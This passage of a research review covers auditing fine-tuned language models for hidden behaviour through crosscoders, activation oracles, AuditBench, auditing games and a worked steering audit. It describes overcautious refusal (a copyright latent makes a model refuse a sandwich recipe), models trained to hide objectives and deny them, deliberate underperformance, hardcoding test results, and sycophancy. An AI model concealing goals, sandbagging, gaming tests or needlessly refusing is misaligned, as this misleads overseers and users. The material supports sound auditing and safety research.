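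In tests with synthetic data, these dedicated latents recovered more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety work, where a missed problem is worse than a false alarm. That seems right as long as the auditor has the resources to check the alarms. Most of the exclusive latents in real models did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

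The main finding is that the method can reveal political and safety-related differences between models without anyone specifying them in advance. Qwen3-8B had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, the model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with either latent had almost no effect on the other model.

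Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological differences, so a copyright latent in gpt-oss-20b is better evidence that the method can find unforeseen differences. Adding the latent made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text it was asked to reproduce.

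In three training runs with different random seeds, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two. An auditor should therefore train more than one crosscoder before treating the absence of a latent as evidence. Larger architectural differences may also require other methods. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variation in activations, but the paper concludes that crosscoders need significant changes to capture such differences well.

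The shared latents can also translate a trait direction from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken extracted persona vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy from Llama, found the shared latents whose Llama decoders were most similar to each vector, and averaged the corresponding Qwen decoders. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original did in Llama. Among 131,072 latents, the closest to the sycophancy vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, and the closest to the hallucination vector only 0.26. An auditor who searches a dictionary for a single "sycophancy" latent may not find one, even if a combination of latents represents the trait well.

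Dedicated latents may not help compare a fine-tuned model with its base, which is the comparison that matters most in this kind of audit. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", apparently near-copies of the same concept in both models' exclusive parts of the dictionary. This resembles latent decoupling, and forcing latents to belong to one model could plausibly encourage it when the two models share almost everything.

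## How well these methods find hidden behaviour

In most of the experiments above, the researchers knew which trait they were looking for. Someone auditing a real fine-tuned model often doesn't, and a method that confirms a known trait may be little help in discovering an unknown one. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well methods discover unknown traits.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is. The first group knows the behaviour, so it can score the second group's answer.

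Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the format in 2025. Their model secretly exploited the errors of reward models, and an open-source copy later served as a test for Diff Mining. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that worked, because the teams could inspect which latents were active. In another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and the auditors could not identify them from their outputs alone.

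People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. But they still used only the model from the original game, and a tool that works on one model may work because of how that model learned its hidden behaviour. AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models and compares several tools, including the activation oracle.

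### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The auditor writes a prompt with a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and adds one vector from the target model at each placeholder:

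$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder $i$ after its second layer, and $v_i$ is the vector from the target model. $v_i$ can be an ordinary activation, an activation difference or the vector of a single latent.

The formula rescales every vector to the length of the oracle's own activation, so the same oracle can handle vectors from different sources. But this discards the length of $v_i$. Two activation differences that point the same way produce the same answer even if one is a hundred times as long, and the small difference left by a harmless fine-tune is rescaled to the same length as a large one. An auditor who wants to know how much a model has changed has to measure the length separately.

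Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a system prompt from the activations the prompt produced, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a passage. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and used activations only from the original model. They then applied the oracle to fine-tuned versions of that model without further training.

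On 20 models trained to conceal a word, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool (one that reads or changes a model's internals). On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, it also matched or beat the best black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

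The test on emergent misalignment is less informative. The oracle received activation differences from six models trained on harmful advice and did about as well as earlier interpretability methods. As in the tests by Minder and colleagues, it only had to identify the subject of the training data to earn a grade of 2 out of 5. Five of the six models were not misaligned outside that subject because their training data included ordinary chat, so the test could hardly show whether an oracle recognises a change of character.

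Oracles also invent details and give answers too vague to be wrong. They can be hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, used activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and inserted them more strongly. The score on their benchmark, where zero is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Using several layers helped most on tasks that compare two models. The improved oracles still hallucinate often.

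The original oracle was right 50% of the time when asked whether a model's written reasoning was sycophantic. This is no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when the reasoning was sycophantic. Ranking the cases by that probability would place a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare the oracle's probabilities across models and ignore its yes-or-no answers.

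Repeated sampling filters out many invented answers. On the concealed-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, though only 19.4% of the cases remained.

### AuditBench

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of the behaviours are obvious, such as flattery. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

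Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model on 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it behaving this way. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them a second time not to confess. Half of the models had supervised training on confessions rewritten to remove the admission. The other half were trained with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions, and these models confessed less.

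The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool.

| Tool given to the agent | Success over all 56 models |
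|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, prompts written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Text completion makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words, and the third tool makes it write the user's next message. None of them helped until a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. Most of the gain came from models trained on synthetic documents. On those models, text completion with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs, perhaps because completing a document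 resembles their training.

The five white-box tools were activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, and steering with two different vectors. One steering vector came from honest and dishonest answers, and the other from prompts prefilled to draw out a confession. Their average benefit depended on how the target had learned its behaviour and its secrecy:

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | White-box tools compared with chat only |
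|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Supervised training | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Transcripts | Supervised training | About 34% in both cases |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Activation oracles and the confession vector were the best of the five tools, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model. White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. For example, one model expressed scepticism towards AI regulation only when a user raised specific legislation. In the easiest version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with the autoencoder and 14 with the oracle, though two of the black-box tools that use a helper model reached 15.

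These results are discouraging for white-box tools in general, but they have limited bearing on comparisons with a base model, because none of the five tools in AuditBench made one, whether through activation differences or crosscoders. Sheshadri and colleagues did recompute directions, extracting the honesty and confession vectors afresh from each target model. They also tried persona vectors for pirate, cartoonishly evil, Shakespearean and paranoid characters, but dropped them because they drew out less evidence than the honesty and confession vectors. This tested whether playing a character makes a model more likely to reveal a secret, and a vector for the hidden trait itself might have done better.

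### From a tool's output to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. In one test, a model read a tool's entire output at once and guessed the behaviour. In another, a judge was told the behaviour and decided whether individual outputs pointed to it. Some tools did well in these tests but didn't help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

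Agents made poor use of the tools for three reasons. First, they often ignored a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never used it. Second, misleading output could distract them. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its effort on these. Third, agents sometimes had the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

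The published scores come from a fairly weak agent, and a stronger one would probably close part of this gap. The last failure is still a reason to be cautious about the lists of tokens and latents in the two preceding sections, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer may miss a clue that looks obvious to researchers who do.

### The Model Organism Lottery

AuditBench's results varied with the training method, but its models also differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours, and a strongly expressed behaviour may be easier to find whatever the training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* removes most of this difference by first matching the models on how strongly they show the behaviour.

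The study covers 61 models with about a billion parameters each, built on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each has one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. Within each model family, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, nearly always within six percentage points. In the OLMo models, the rates were roughly 31% for baking, 12% for food and 80% for submarines.

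Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished chat model. They use transcripts, synthetic documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Each of these three approaches has a version with unrelated data and one without. The seventh method, called integrated training, is meant to be more realistic. It repeats OLMo's original DPO run, an ordinary stage of post-training on about 378,000 pairs, with less than 2.5% of the data altered or added to carry the quirk.

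Another 96 models were made by distillation. For each one, a teacher model with a quirk answered a set of prompts, and a student model from the other model family was trained on those answers until it showed the quirk about as often as its teacher.

In the main test, an activation oracle described the activation differences on prompts unrelated to the quirk. An investigating model then used these descriptions to guess what fine-tuning had changed.

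| Models | Average share of correct identifications |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Integrated training, the most realistic method, produced some of the models that were hardest to read, even though they showed their quirks as often as the others. These models scored lowest or second lowest in nearly every family with both oracles and steering. The logit lens was an exception, since it worked fairly well on the integrated Italian-food model. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods varied by quirk and between OLMo and Gemma. Shuffling the training data made little difference, at least for the baking quirk, so these changes in ranking are unlikely to be random variation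 between runs.

*The Model Organism Lottery* suggests that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student learns only from its teacher's normal-looking answers, so it would not pick up that style. This is plausible, but students were also quite easy to read when their teachers had only been instructed to show the quirk. These teachers and some of their students also showed the quirk in unrelated contexts, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

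### Ancestor and sibling references

All these differences depend on which model the auditor subtracts. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares two choices, an ancestor and a sibling. The ancestor is the last checkpoint that all models in a family share, from before the DPO stage. The sibling went through ordinary DPO, with the data in a different order and no quirk. It has had about as much general training as the models under test, but none of them descends from it.

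If $h_M$, $h_A$ and $h_S$ are the activations of the model under test, the ancestor and the sibling on the same token, then

$$h_M - h_A = (h_M - h_S) + (h_S - h_A).$$

The last term is the effect of ordinary post-training, which the ancestor difference includes and the sibling difference removes. Suppose ordinary training shifts the activations by $(3, 0)$ and the quirk adds $(0, 1)$. The ancestor difference is then $(3, 1)$, and the quirk accounts for a tenth of its squared length. The sibling difference is $(0, 1)$, plus any noise from training the two models separately.

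In the experiments, oracles and steering often gave roughly similar results with either reference model, so the choice mattered less for them than this example suggests. Logit-lens results differed widely between the two references, so an auditor who relies on the logit lens should try more than one before trusting a list of tokens.

The main Lottery results use the ancestor, which is not always the base model an auditor would use. Most of the OLMo models started from a checkpoint that had already gone through DPO, so an auditor who has that checkpoint could make a cleaner comparison. The published scores may understate what such an auditor would find, though probably not by much for oracles, because the two references were so similar. The integrated models did start from the ancestor, but the comparison still mixes the quirk with everything else that DPO changed. Comparing with a sibling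 can separate the quirk from those other changes, but someone has to repeat the training without the quirk to produce one.

Having a reference to compare against clearly helped. Oracles and the logit lens generally did better with activation differences than with the fine-tuned model's activations alone, as long as the signal exceeded the noise.

### A weak signal from sparse autoencoders

*The Model Organism Lottery* leaves sparse autoencoders out of its main results because they produced almost no usable signal. The researchers took a published autoencoder for Gemma 3 with 16,384 latents and ranked the latents by how much more active they were in the fine-tuned model than in its ancestor. They then used a judge for each quirk to measure what share of the top 150 had labels related to it. To estimate the noise, they applied each judge to models with a different quirk.

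On general prompts, only one of 12 models exceeded the noise level, with a score of 0.062 against 0.057. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models exceeded the noise level, but an auditor would have to know the subject already to choose those prompts. Food prompts helped much less.

Several limitations weaken this evidence against the method. Each noise estimate uses only seven control scores, and the dictionary came from a single layer and was far smaller than the one that revealed GPT-4o's "toxic persona" latent. The Lottery also did not test crosscoders. The result still agrees with AuditBench, where a different autoencoder on a much larger model gave little benefit overall.

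### Damaged organisms

Planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that distort a test. *How to train your model organism* found that some models in one published suite had learned to answer decision questions with only "yes" or "no" and could no longer explain their answers. Auditors learn little from questioning such models, so black-box methods look worse than they are. In AuditBench, a mistake in the training data led the KTO models to write the user's next message as well as their own, and the researchers had to correct the data and retrain them.

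*How to train your model organism* proposes checking every organism for general knowledge, quality of conversation, and how natural its reasoning and activations look compared with the base model's. Among the 19 Lottery OLMo models the researchers checked, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). So although crude training can make a behaviour easier to read, it can also hide the behaviour by degrading the model.

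The suite consists of versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with one of three planted biases in medical questions. The models diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treat young patients more aggressively, or give Asian patients lower doses. An agent audited 163 of these models, starting from ten biased answers. White-box tools helped the agent learn more about the racial bias than it did from questioning alone, but honesty steering lowered the average grade for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Questioning alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

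The link between damage and legibility was inconsistent here too. Among the models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy showed more signs of the bias in a token readout similar to the logit lens. Among those with the gender bias, the models that conversed better showed fewer signs of it. These are all correlations, so they don't show that the damage itself changed the readouts.

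For building better organisms, the researchers recommend DPO over supervised training, and averaging the finished weights with those of the base model:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

In one model with the age bias, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same and made the model more like its base in other respects. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to be useful.

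### Behaviour that nobody planted

Tests on natural behaviour avoid these problems, but they need another source of correct answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, obtained them by editing prompts. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then changes one feature of the prompt at a time and measures whether the behaviour stops. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses.

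The researchers then showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences. Opus predicted no better with any of these tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for a second target model and for predictors from OpenAI and Google.

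The tools' output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

This is strong evidence that these tools are poor at explaining why a model responded as it did to a particular prompt. But the aim of auditing a fine-tuned model is to find what training changed, and an auditor can compare the model with its base. None of the tools in this experiment made that comparison.

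### Do planted behaviours flatter the methods?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that similar tools succeed in auditing games because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of its subject even on unrelated text, as Minder and colleagues found. An auditor then only has to notice the concept that doesn't belong. A natural behaviour often depends on something already in the prompt, so no concept looks out of place. On this view, *Delta-Crosscoder*'s success on all ten of its model organisms partly reflects how they were trained. The Lottery's integrated and distilled models support this criticism, because they showed the behaviour just as strongly but had a much fainter trace.

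The usual reply to this criticism is that tests need known answers. Developers most want interpretability tools for questions that no other method can answer, such as whether a model internally represents its situation as a likely test, but nobody can check a tool's answers to those questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues accept this reply, even though their own results support the criticism. They defend their prompt-editing test as a proxy with known answers, useful mainly because failing it suggests that a tool will also fail in harder cases.

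Both positions seem right. A method that fails on an easy model organism will probably fail on a harder one, so failures in these games generalise better than successes. Some planted behaviours are also hard to find. On AuditBench's most difficult models, which were trained on transcripts and then with KTO, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

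The criticism is also somewhat less damaging for audits of fine-tuned models than for audits of general chat models, because a company's fine-tune, like a model organism, has a known starting point. If its training data are a broad mixture with a little bad data, it most closely resembles the Lottery's integrated models.

Researchers can also test these methods on behaviours already known to occur in ordinary models. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. A large automated search had found prompts that cause this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. The researchers fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of each behaviour while letting only a small random part of the trainable parameters change,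 on the assumption that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has it. With 5% of the parameters, invented code execution reached 64% of its level under full training, while the other two behaviours reached 0%.

Ordinary safety training probably discourages anger and drug recommendations more than false claims about code, which could explain some of the contrast. In Gemma 3 27B, the same method picked out a known tendency to express distress, where the comparison behaviours were harmless, such as answering in Greek. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, after the researchers had selected models that clearly showed their planted behaviour. The auditor doesn't need the prompt that triggers a behaviour, but has to guess the behaviour, as with a recomputed trait direction. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic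 audit.

### No steered or ablated models

None of the suites described here contains a model trained with preventative steering or concept ablation. The models' behaviours come from supervised training, DPO, KTO or distillation. The closest experiment is Minder and colleagues' concept ablation, described earlier, which concerned false facts rather than a character trait.

AuditBench trains models not to confess their hidden behaviour, which is partly analogous to steering and ablation because it also suppresses a sign that an auditor might look for. But this training targets what the model writes, while steering and ablation change the activations that white-box tools read. An auditor therefore can't use AuditBench scores to predict how well those tools would work on a steered model.

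Unlike ordinary model organisms, some models in such a benchmark might not have the trait, because steering may have succeeded. A tool that reports nothing about those models would be correct. The builders would first have to test the models' behaviour, including under unusual prompts, to establish which ones still had the trait.

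## Designing an audit of a steered or ablated model

Researchers have tested the methods above separately, so an auditor of a steered model has to combine them. The worked example below shows one way to do that. Its design comes from published methods, but the company and all the numbers are fictional.

The company wants to turn an open-weight chat model with eight billion parameters into a mathematics tutor. It fine-tunes the model on 5,000 conversations between students and human tutors, who explain well but often tell students that a wrong answer is right. To keep the model from learning this sycophancy along with the explanations, the company adds a sycophancy vector $v$ during fine-tuning and removes it before release. The auditor must determine whether the released model is more sycophantic than the original and, if so, which directions produce the increase.

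### Four models

| Model | Tutors' replies in the training data | Vector added during training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No fine-tuning | No |
| Benign | Rewritten to correct students' mistakes | No |
| Unsteered | Original, often flattering | No |
| Steered | Original, often flattering | Yes |

Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Benign with base | Learning to tutor, and the effects of fine-tuning in general |
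| Unsteered with benign | The flattery in the data |
| Steered with unsteered | The intervention |
| Steered with benign | Flattery that got past the intervention, plus the intervention's own side effects |
| Steered with base | All of these at once |

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same four models in nine experiments on suppressing one trait while teaching another. In one experiment, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, so they trained the benign model on harmless answers in French. Preventative steering was one of the methods they compared. They insist on measuring the wanted trait too, because an intervention that stopped the model from learning would suppress any unwanted trait perfectly. They compared only the models' behaviour, not their activations.

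The benign model is easy to leave out, and Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier test of model diffing that included one. For each of their models with a hidden trigger, they trained a benign control on the same prompts but with only normal answers. Comparison with these controls ruled out two apparent detections. In one case, the model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger word. Refusal words ranked high in its weight changes, which looked like a trace of the hidden behaviour. But they ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger, so the method had only detected training on refusals.

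### Subtracting the differences

Let $h$ be a model's average activation on a shared set of texts. The steered model's total change from the base is the sum of three steps:

$$h_{\text{steered}} - h_{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(h_{\text{benign}} - h_{\text{base}})}_{\text{learning to tutor}} + \underbrace{(h_{\text{unsteered}} - h_{\text{benign}})}_{\text{flattery in the data}} + \underbrace{(h_{\text{steered}} - h_{\text{unsteered}})}_{\text{intervention}}$$

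The arithmetic always holds, but each label is right only if the neighbouring models differ solely in what it names. The three fine-tunes should therefore use the same student messages, learning rate and number of steps.

Suppose that three directions matter. The first is $v$, the second is another direction that promotes flattery, and the third represents tutoring. On tutoring prompts, the auditor measures these changes from the base:

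| Model | Average change from the base |
|---|---|
| Benign | (0, 0, 3) |
| Unsteered | (4, 3, 3) |
| Steered | (0, 2.5, 3) |

After subtracting the benign model, the remaining change is $(0, 2.5, 0)$, the sum of $(4, 3, 0)$ from the flattering data and $(-4, -0.5, 0)$ from the intervention. Steering removed the whole change along $v$ but only a sixth of the change along the other direction. A well-chosen dose should have shrunk both together, so this looks like rerouting. In an ablated model, the change outside the ablated directions could be larger than in the unsteered model.

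Without the benign model, the auditor would have only the vector $(0, 2.5, 3)$. Tutoring accounts for 9 of the vector's squared length of 15.25, so translating it into words might well produce a list about mathematics lessons.

The subtraction cannot show whether the intervention would have had the same effect on other data. Chen and Arditi found that preventative steering lowers sycophancy even when the training data are benign. An auditor can measure that effect directly by training a fifth model on the benign data with steering. This is worth doing if the steered model ends up below the base model on the trait, or if another trait has changed.

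### When only the base and the final model are available

An outside auditor often has no access to the company's data, but can test whether the released model flatters more than its base, which is the main question, using only those two models. The auditor can compare their behaviour, recompute the trait direction and measure the activation difference, but cannot determine how much flattery the steering prevented, or whether a change came from the data or from the steering.

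Training data can account for much of a model's behavior. Even without steering, the models that Tang and colleagues trained on hallucinated data complied with harmful requests far more often than those trained on sycophantic data. An auditor with only one of these models might blame an intervention for behavior caused by the training data.

The auditor can partly replace the benign model by fine-tuning the base on public tutoring conversations. Subtracting this substitute should remove much of the tutoring component, though not all of it, because the data differ. The auditor has no comparable substitute for the unsteered model.

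### Choosing the texts

The audit needs three kinds of text, because no single kind can expose all five outcomes that an intervention can have.

| Texts | Outcomes they can expose |
|---|---|
| Unrelated web text | Rerouting, partial suppression or side effects, if they shift activations on every text |
| Ordinary prompts that invite flattery or test other traits | Partial suppression, rerouting and side effects; also removal, if all the checks agree |
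| Prompts resembling the training context | Behaviour that appears only in some contexts |

Unrelated text is useful when an auditor does not know what to look for, but it may not reveal a trace of the fine-tuning. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models talked about whales when triggered. Their penalty on ordinary answers moved the highest-ranked whale-related word in Diff Mining's list from first to 8,582nd, but comparing weights still ranked a whale-related word first. The weight comparison takes the difference between the two models' matrices that write into the residual stream, finds its main directions and translates them into tokens. In 11 of 12 tests, its top ten included a word related to the hidden behaviour. It misses changes confined to matrices that only read the residual stream, so it complements the activation difference but cannot replace it.

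For ordinary prompts, the auditor can copy Riché and colleagues, who rewrote user messages to include a mistaken opinion and scored 200 answers for each trait.

The prompts that resemble the training context should include the company's own system prompt, students' wrong answers and the layout of the training conversations. Riché and colleagues also tested less obvious variants of the system prompt, which negated the training instruction, copied its sentence structure or reused a keyword in a harmless sense. They ran these probes on steered and ablated models as well as on models trained with inoculation prompting. A steering vector has no wording to imitate, so the auditor can base the variants on the prompts used to extract it.

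Auditors need to read results on such prompts question by question, because an average can hide the one question on which a model behaves badly. In *Conditional misalignment*, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code in the training data, but the rate on some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The pattern held when the experimenters trained six models instead of three at the relevant shares.

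### The order of the checks

Behaviour comes first because it is the only direct measure of the trait, and because the later checks are hard to interpret without it. The auditor in the example gets these results:

| | Base | Benign | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a mistaken user, ordinary prompts | 12% | 14% | 78% | 16% |
| Agrees with a wrong answer, tutoring prompts | 13% | 15% | 84% | 41% |
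| Complies with a harmful request | 9% | 10% | 15% | 4% |
| Explains the mathematics well | 52% | 81% | 80% | 77% |

Riché and colleagues summarise such results as suppression strength, where $T$ is how often a model shows the trait:

$$\text{suppression strength} = \frac{T_{\text{unsteered}} - T_{\text{steered}}}{T_{\text{unsteered}} - T_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the steered model has returned to the base model's level. Here the value is 0.94 on ordinary prompts but 0.61 on tutoring prompts. By the same measure, the steered Qwen model that scored 33.3 for evil in Grant and colleagues' experiment has a value of 0.64.

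Compliance with harmful requests has also fallen below the base model's level, so the auditor should check whether the tutor now refuses harmless requests. Tang and colleagues' benchmarks gave conflicting results on the side effects of sycophancy steering, which is a good reason to use several. Side effects can also be hard to predict. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suppressing a habit of answering in Spanish changed how strongly models learned to write in capitals, and the paper could not explain why.

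The auditor next recomputes the trait direction on the steered model and takes the four readings (both models' activations along both vectors). Suppose the recomputed direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the shifts are the same on the models' own answers as on the shared text. The steered model's shift along $v$ is zero, but its shift along the recomputed direction is $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2.0$. The benign model has not shifted along either direction, so ordinary fine-tuning does not explain the result.

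The auditor next examines the part of the activation difference that lies outside the directions the company steered. This check does not depend on having extracted the right trait vector. With the benign model subtracted, this part has a length of 2.5, compared with 3 in the unsteered model. The auditor can translate it into words or steer with it to see whether it involves flattery.

A crosscoder trained on text that includes tutoring conversations can then split the change into latents. The benign model is the control, so latents that also appear in a crosscoder trained on the base and benign models probably represent tutoring.

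The last step is to test the best candidates causally. The auditor adds a latent's decoder vector to the base model to see whether flattery appears, and subtracts it from the steered model to see whether flattery falls. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's procedure is a good template. They set a limit on incoherent answers, used separate prompts for selection and evaluation, and averaged two judges' scores in the final evaluation.

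Suppose adding one latent raises the base model's flattery on tutoring prompts from 13% to 58%, and subtracting it lowers the steered model's from 41% to 19%, while random latents change neither by more than three percentage points. This is strong evidence that the latent controls much of the remaining flattery. If only the addition had worked, the steered model might be producing its flattery through a different mechanism. If only the subtraction had worked, the latent might be necessary for any tutoring answer, so the auditor should also check that subtracting it doesn't make the explanations worse.

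### What each pattern of results permits

| Behaviour of the steered model | Internal checks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters more than the base on ordinary prompts | Shift along both the old and the recomputed direction | Partial suppression |
| Flatters more than the base on ordinary prompts | Shift along the recomputed direction only, and the causal test succeeds outside the steered direction | Rerouting |
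| Flatters more than the base only on tutoring prompts | Negative on ordinary prompts | Behaviour tied to a context; the auditor should repeat the internal checks on tutoring prompts |
| Flatters more than the base | All negative | The trait is present and the internal checks have missed it |
| Flattery normal, but another trait differs from the unsteered and benign models | Any | Probable side effect of the intervention |
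| Normal | The recomputed vector steers well, but ordinary answers have not shifted along it | The model can represent flattery, as the base probably can; no evidence of a disposition |
| Normal | A larger change than in the benign model, but no causal effect on flattery | Unexplained change, worth testing against other traits |
| Normal | All negative | No sign of the trait, down to the level the audit can detect |

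The tutor flatters mainly on tutoring prompts, and the checks on those prompts point to rerouting, so both descriptions apply.

### When every check is negative

How much a clean result means depends on how often the audit would have detected a real problem. If it detects a proportion $d$ of models that have the trait and raises a false alarm on a proportion $a$ of those that do not, a clean result multiplies the odds that the trait is absent by

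$$\frac{1-a}{1-d}.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $a = 0.1$ the factor is 9, so an auditor who started at even odds would become 90% confident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, activation oracles correctly identified the planted behaviour only 10.8% of the time in the most realistically trained models. Using that rate as $d$ and assuming no false alarms gives a factor of 1.12, so a clean result from such a check alone would barely move the same auditor, from 50% to about 53%.

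An auditor can estimate $d$ by running the whole audit on models known to flatter. The unsteered model is an easy case. Versions steered less strongly are a fairer test because their flattery is closer to the level that would worry the company.

Sample size limits the behavioural check. With 200 independent answers from each model and a base rate of about 13%, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly 6.6 percentage points, so the audit could miss a rise from 13% to 18%. Answers to the same question also tend to resemble one another. Riché and colleagues note that their intervals for emergent misalignment treat 480 answers to 48 questions as independent. If $m$ answers to each question have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only

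$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m = 10$ answers per question and a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ between answers to the same question, the 480 answers give about as much precision as 130 independent ones. Adding questions would help more than adding answers to each question.

Sampling a model's responses can miss rare behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that emergent misalignment becomes much rarer, and can be very hard to observe, when only a small part of the training data is bad. Goodfire amplifies the effect of fine-tuning by taking the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' next-token scores and adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's scores. Behaviour that was too rare to sample can then become common. The auditor still has to find a prompt that produces the behaviour without amplification, because the developer will release the unamplified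 model.

An automated search can look for such prompts. Riché and colleagues ran 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models, kept the 50 most damaging prompts for each model, and tested every model on the combined list. It makes sense to include the unsteered model in the search, because prompts that lead it to flatter users are good candidates for testing the steered one.

### Multiple comparisons

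An audit of eight traits on three kinds of text at four layers makes 96 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant even if nothing had changed. The simplest protection is to choose the main tests in advance (here, flattery on ordinary and tutoring prompts) and to confirm any other finding on fresh prompts.

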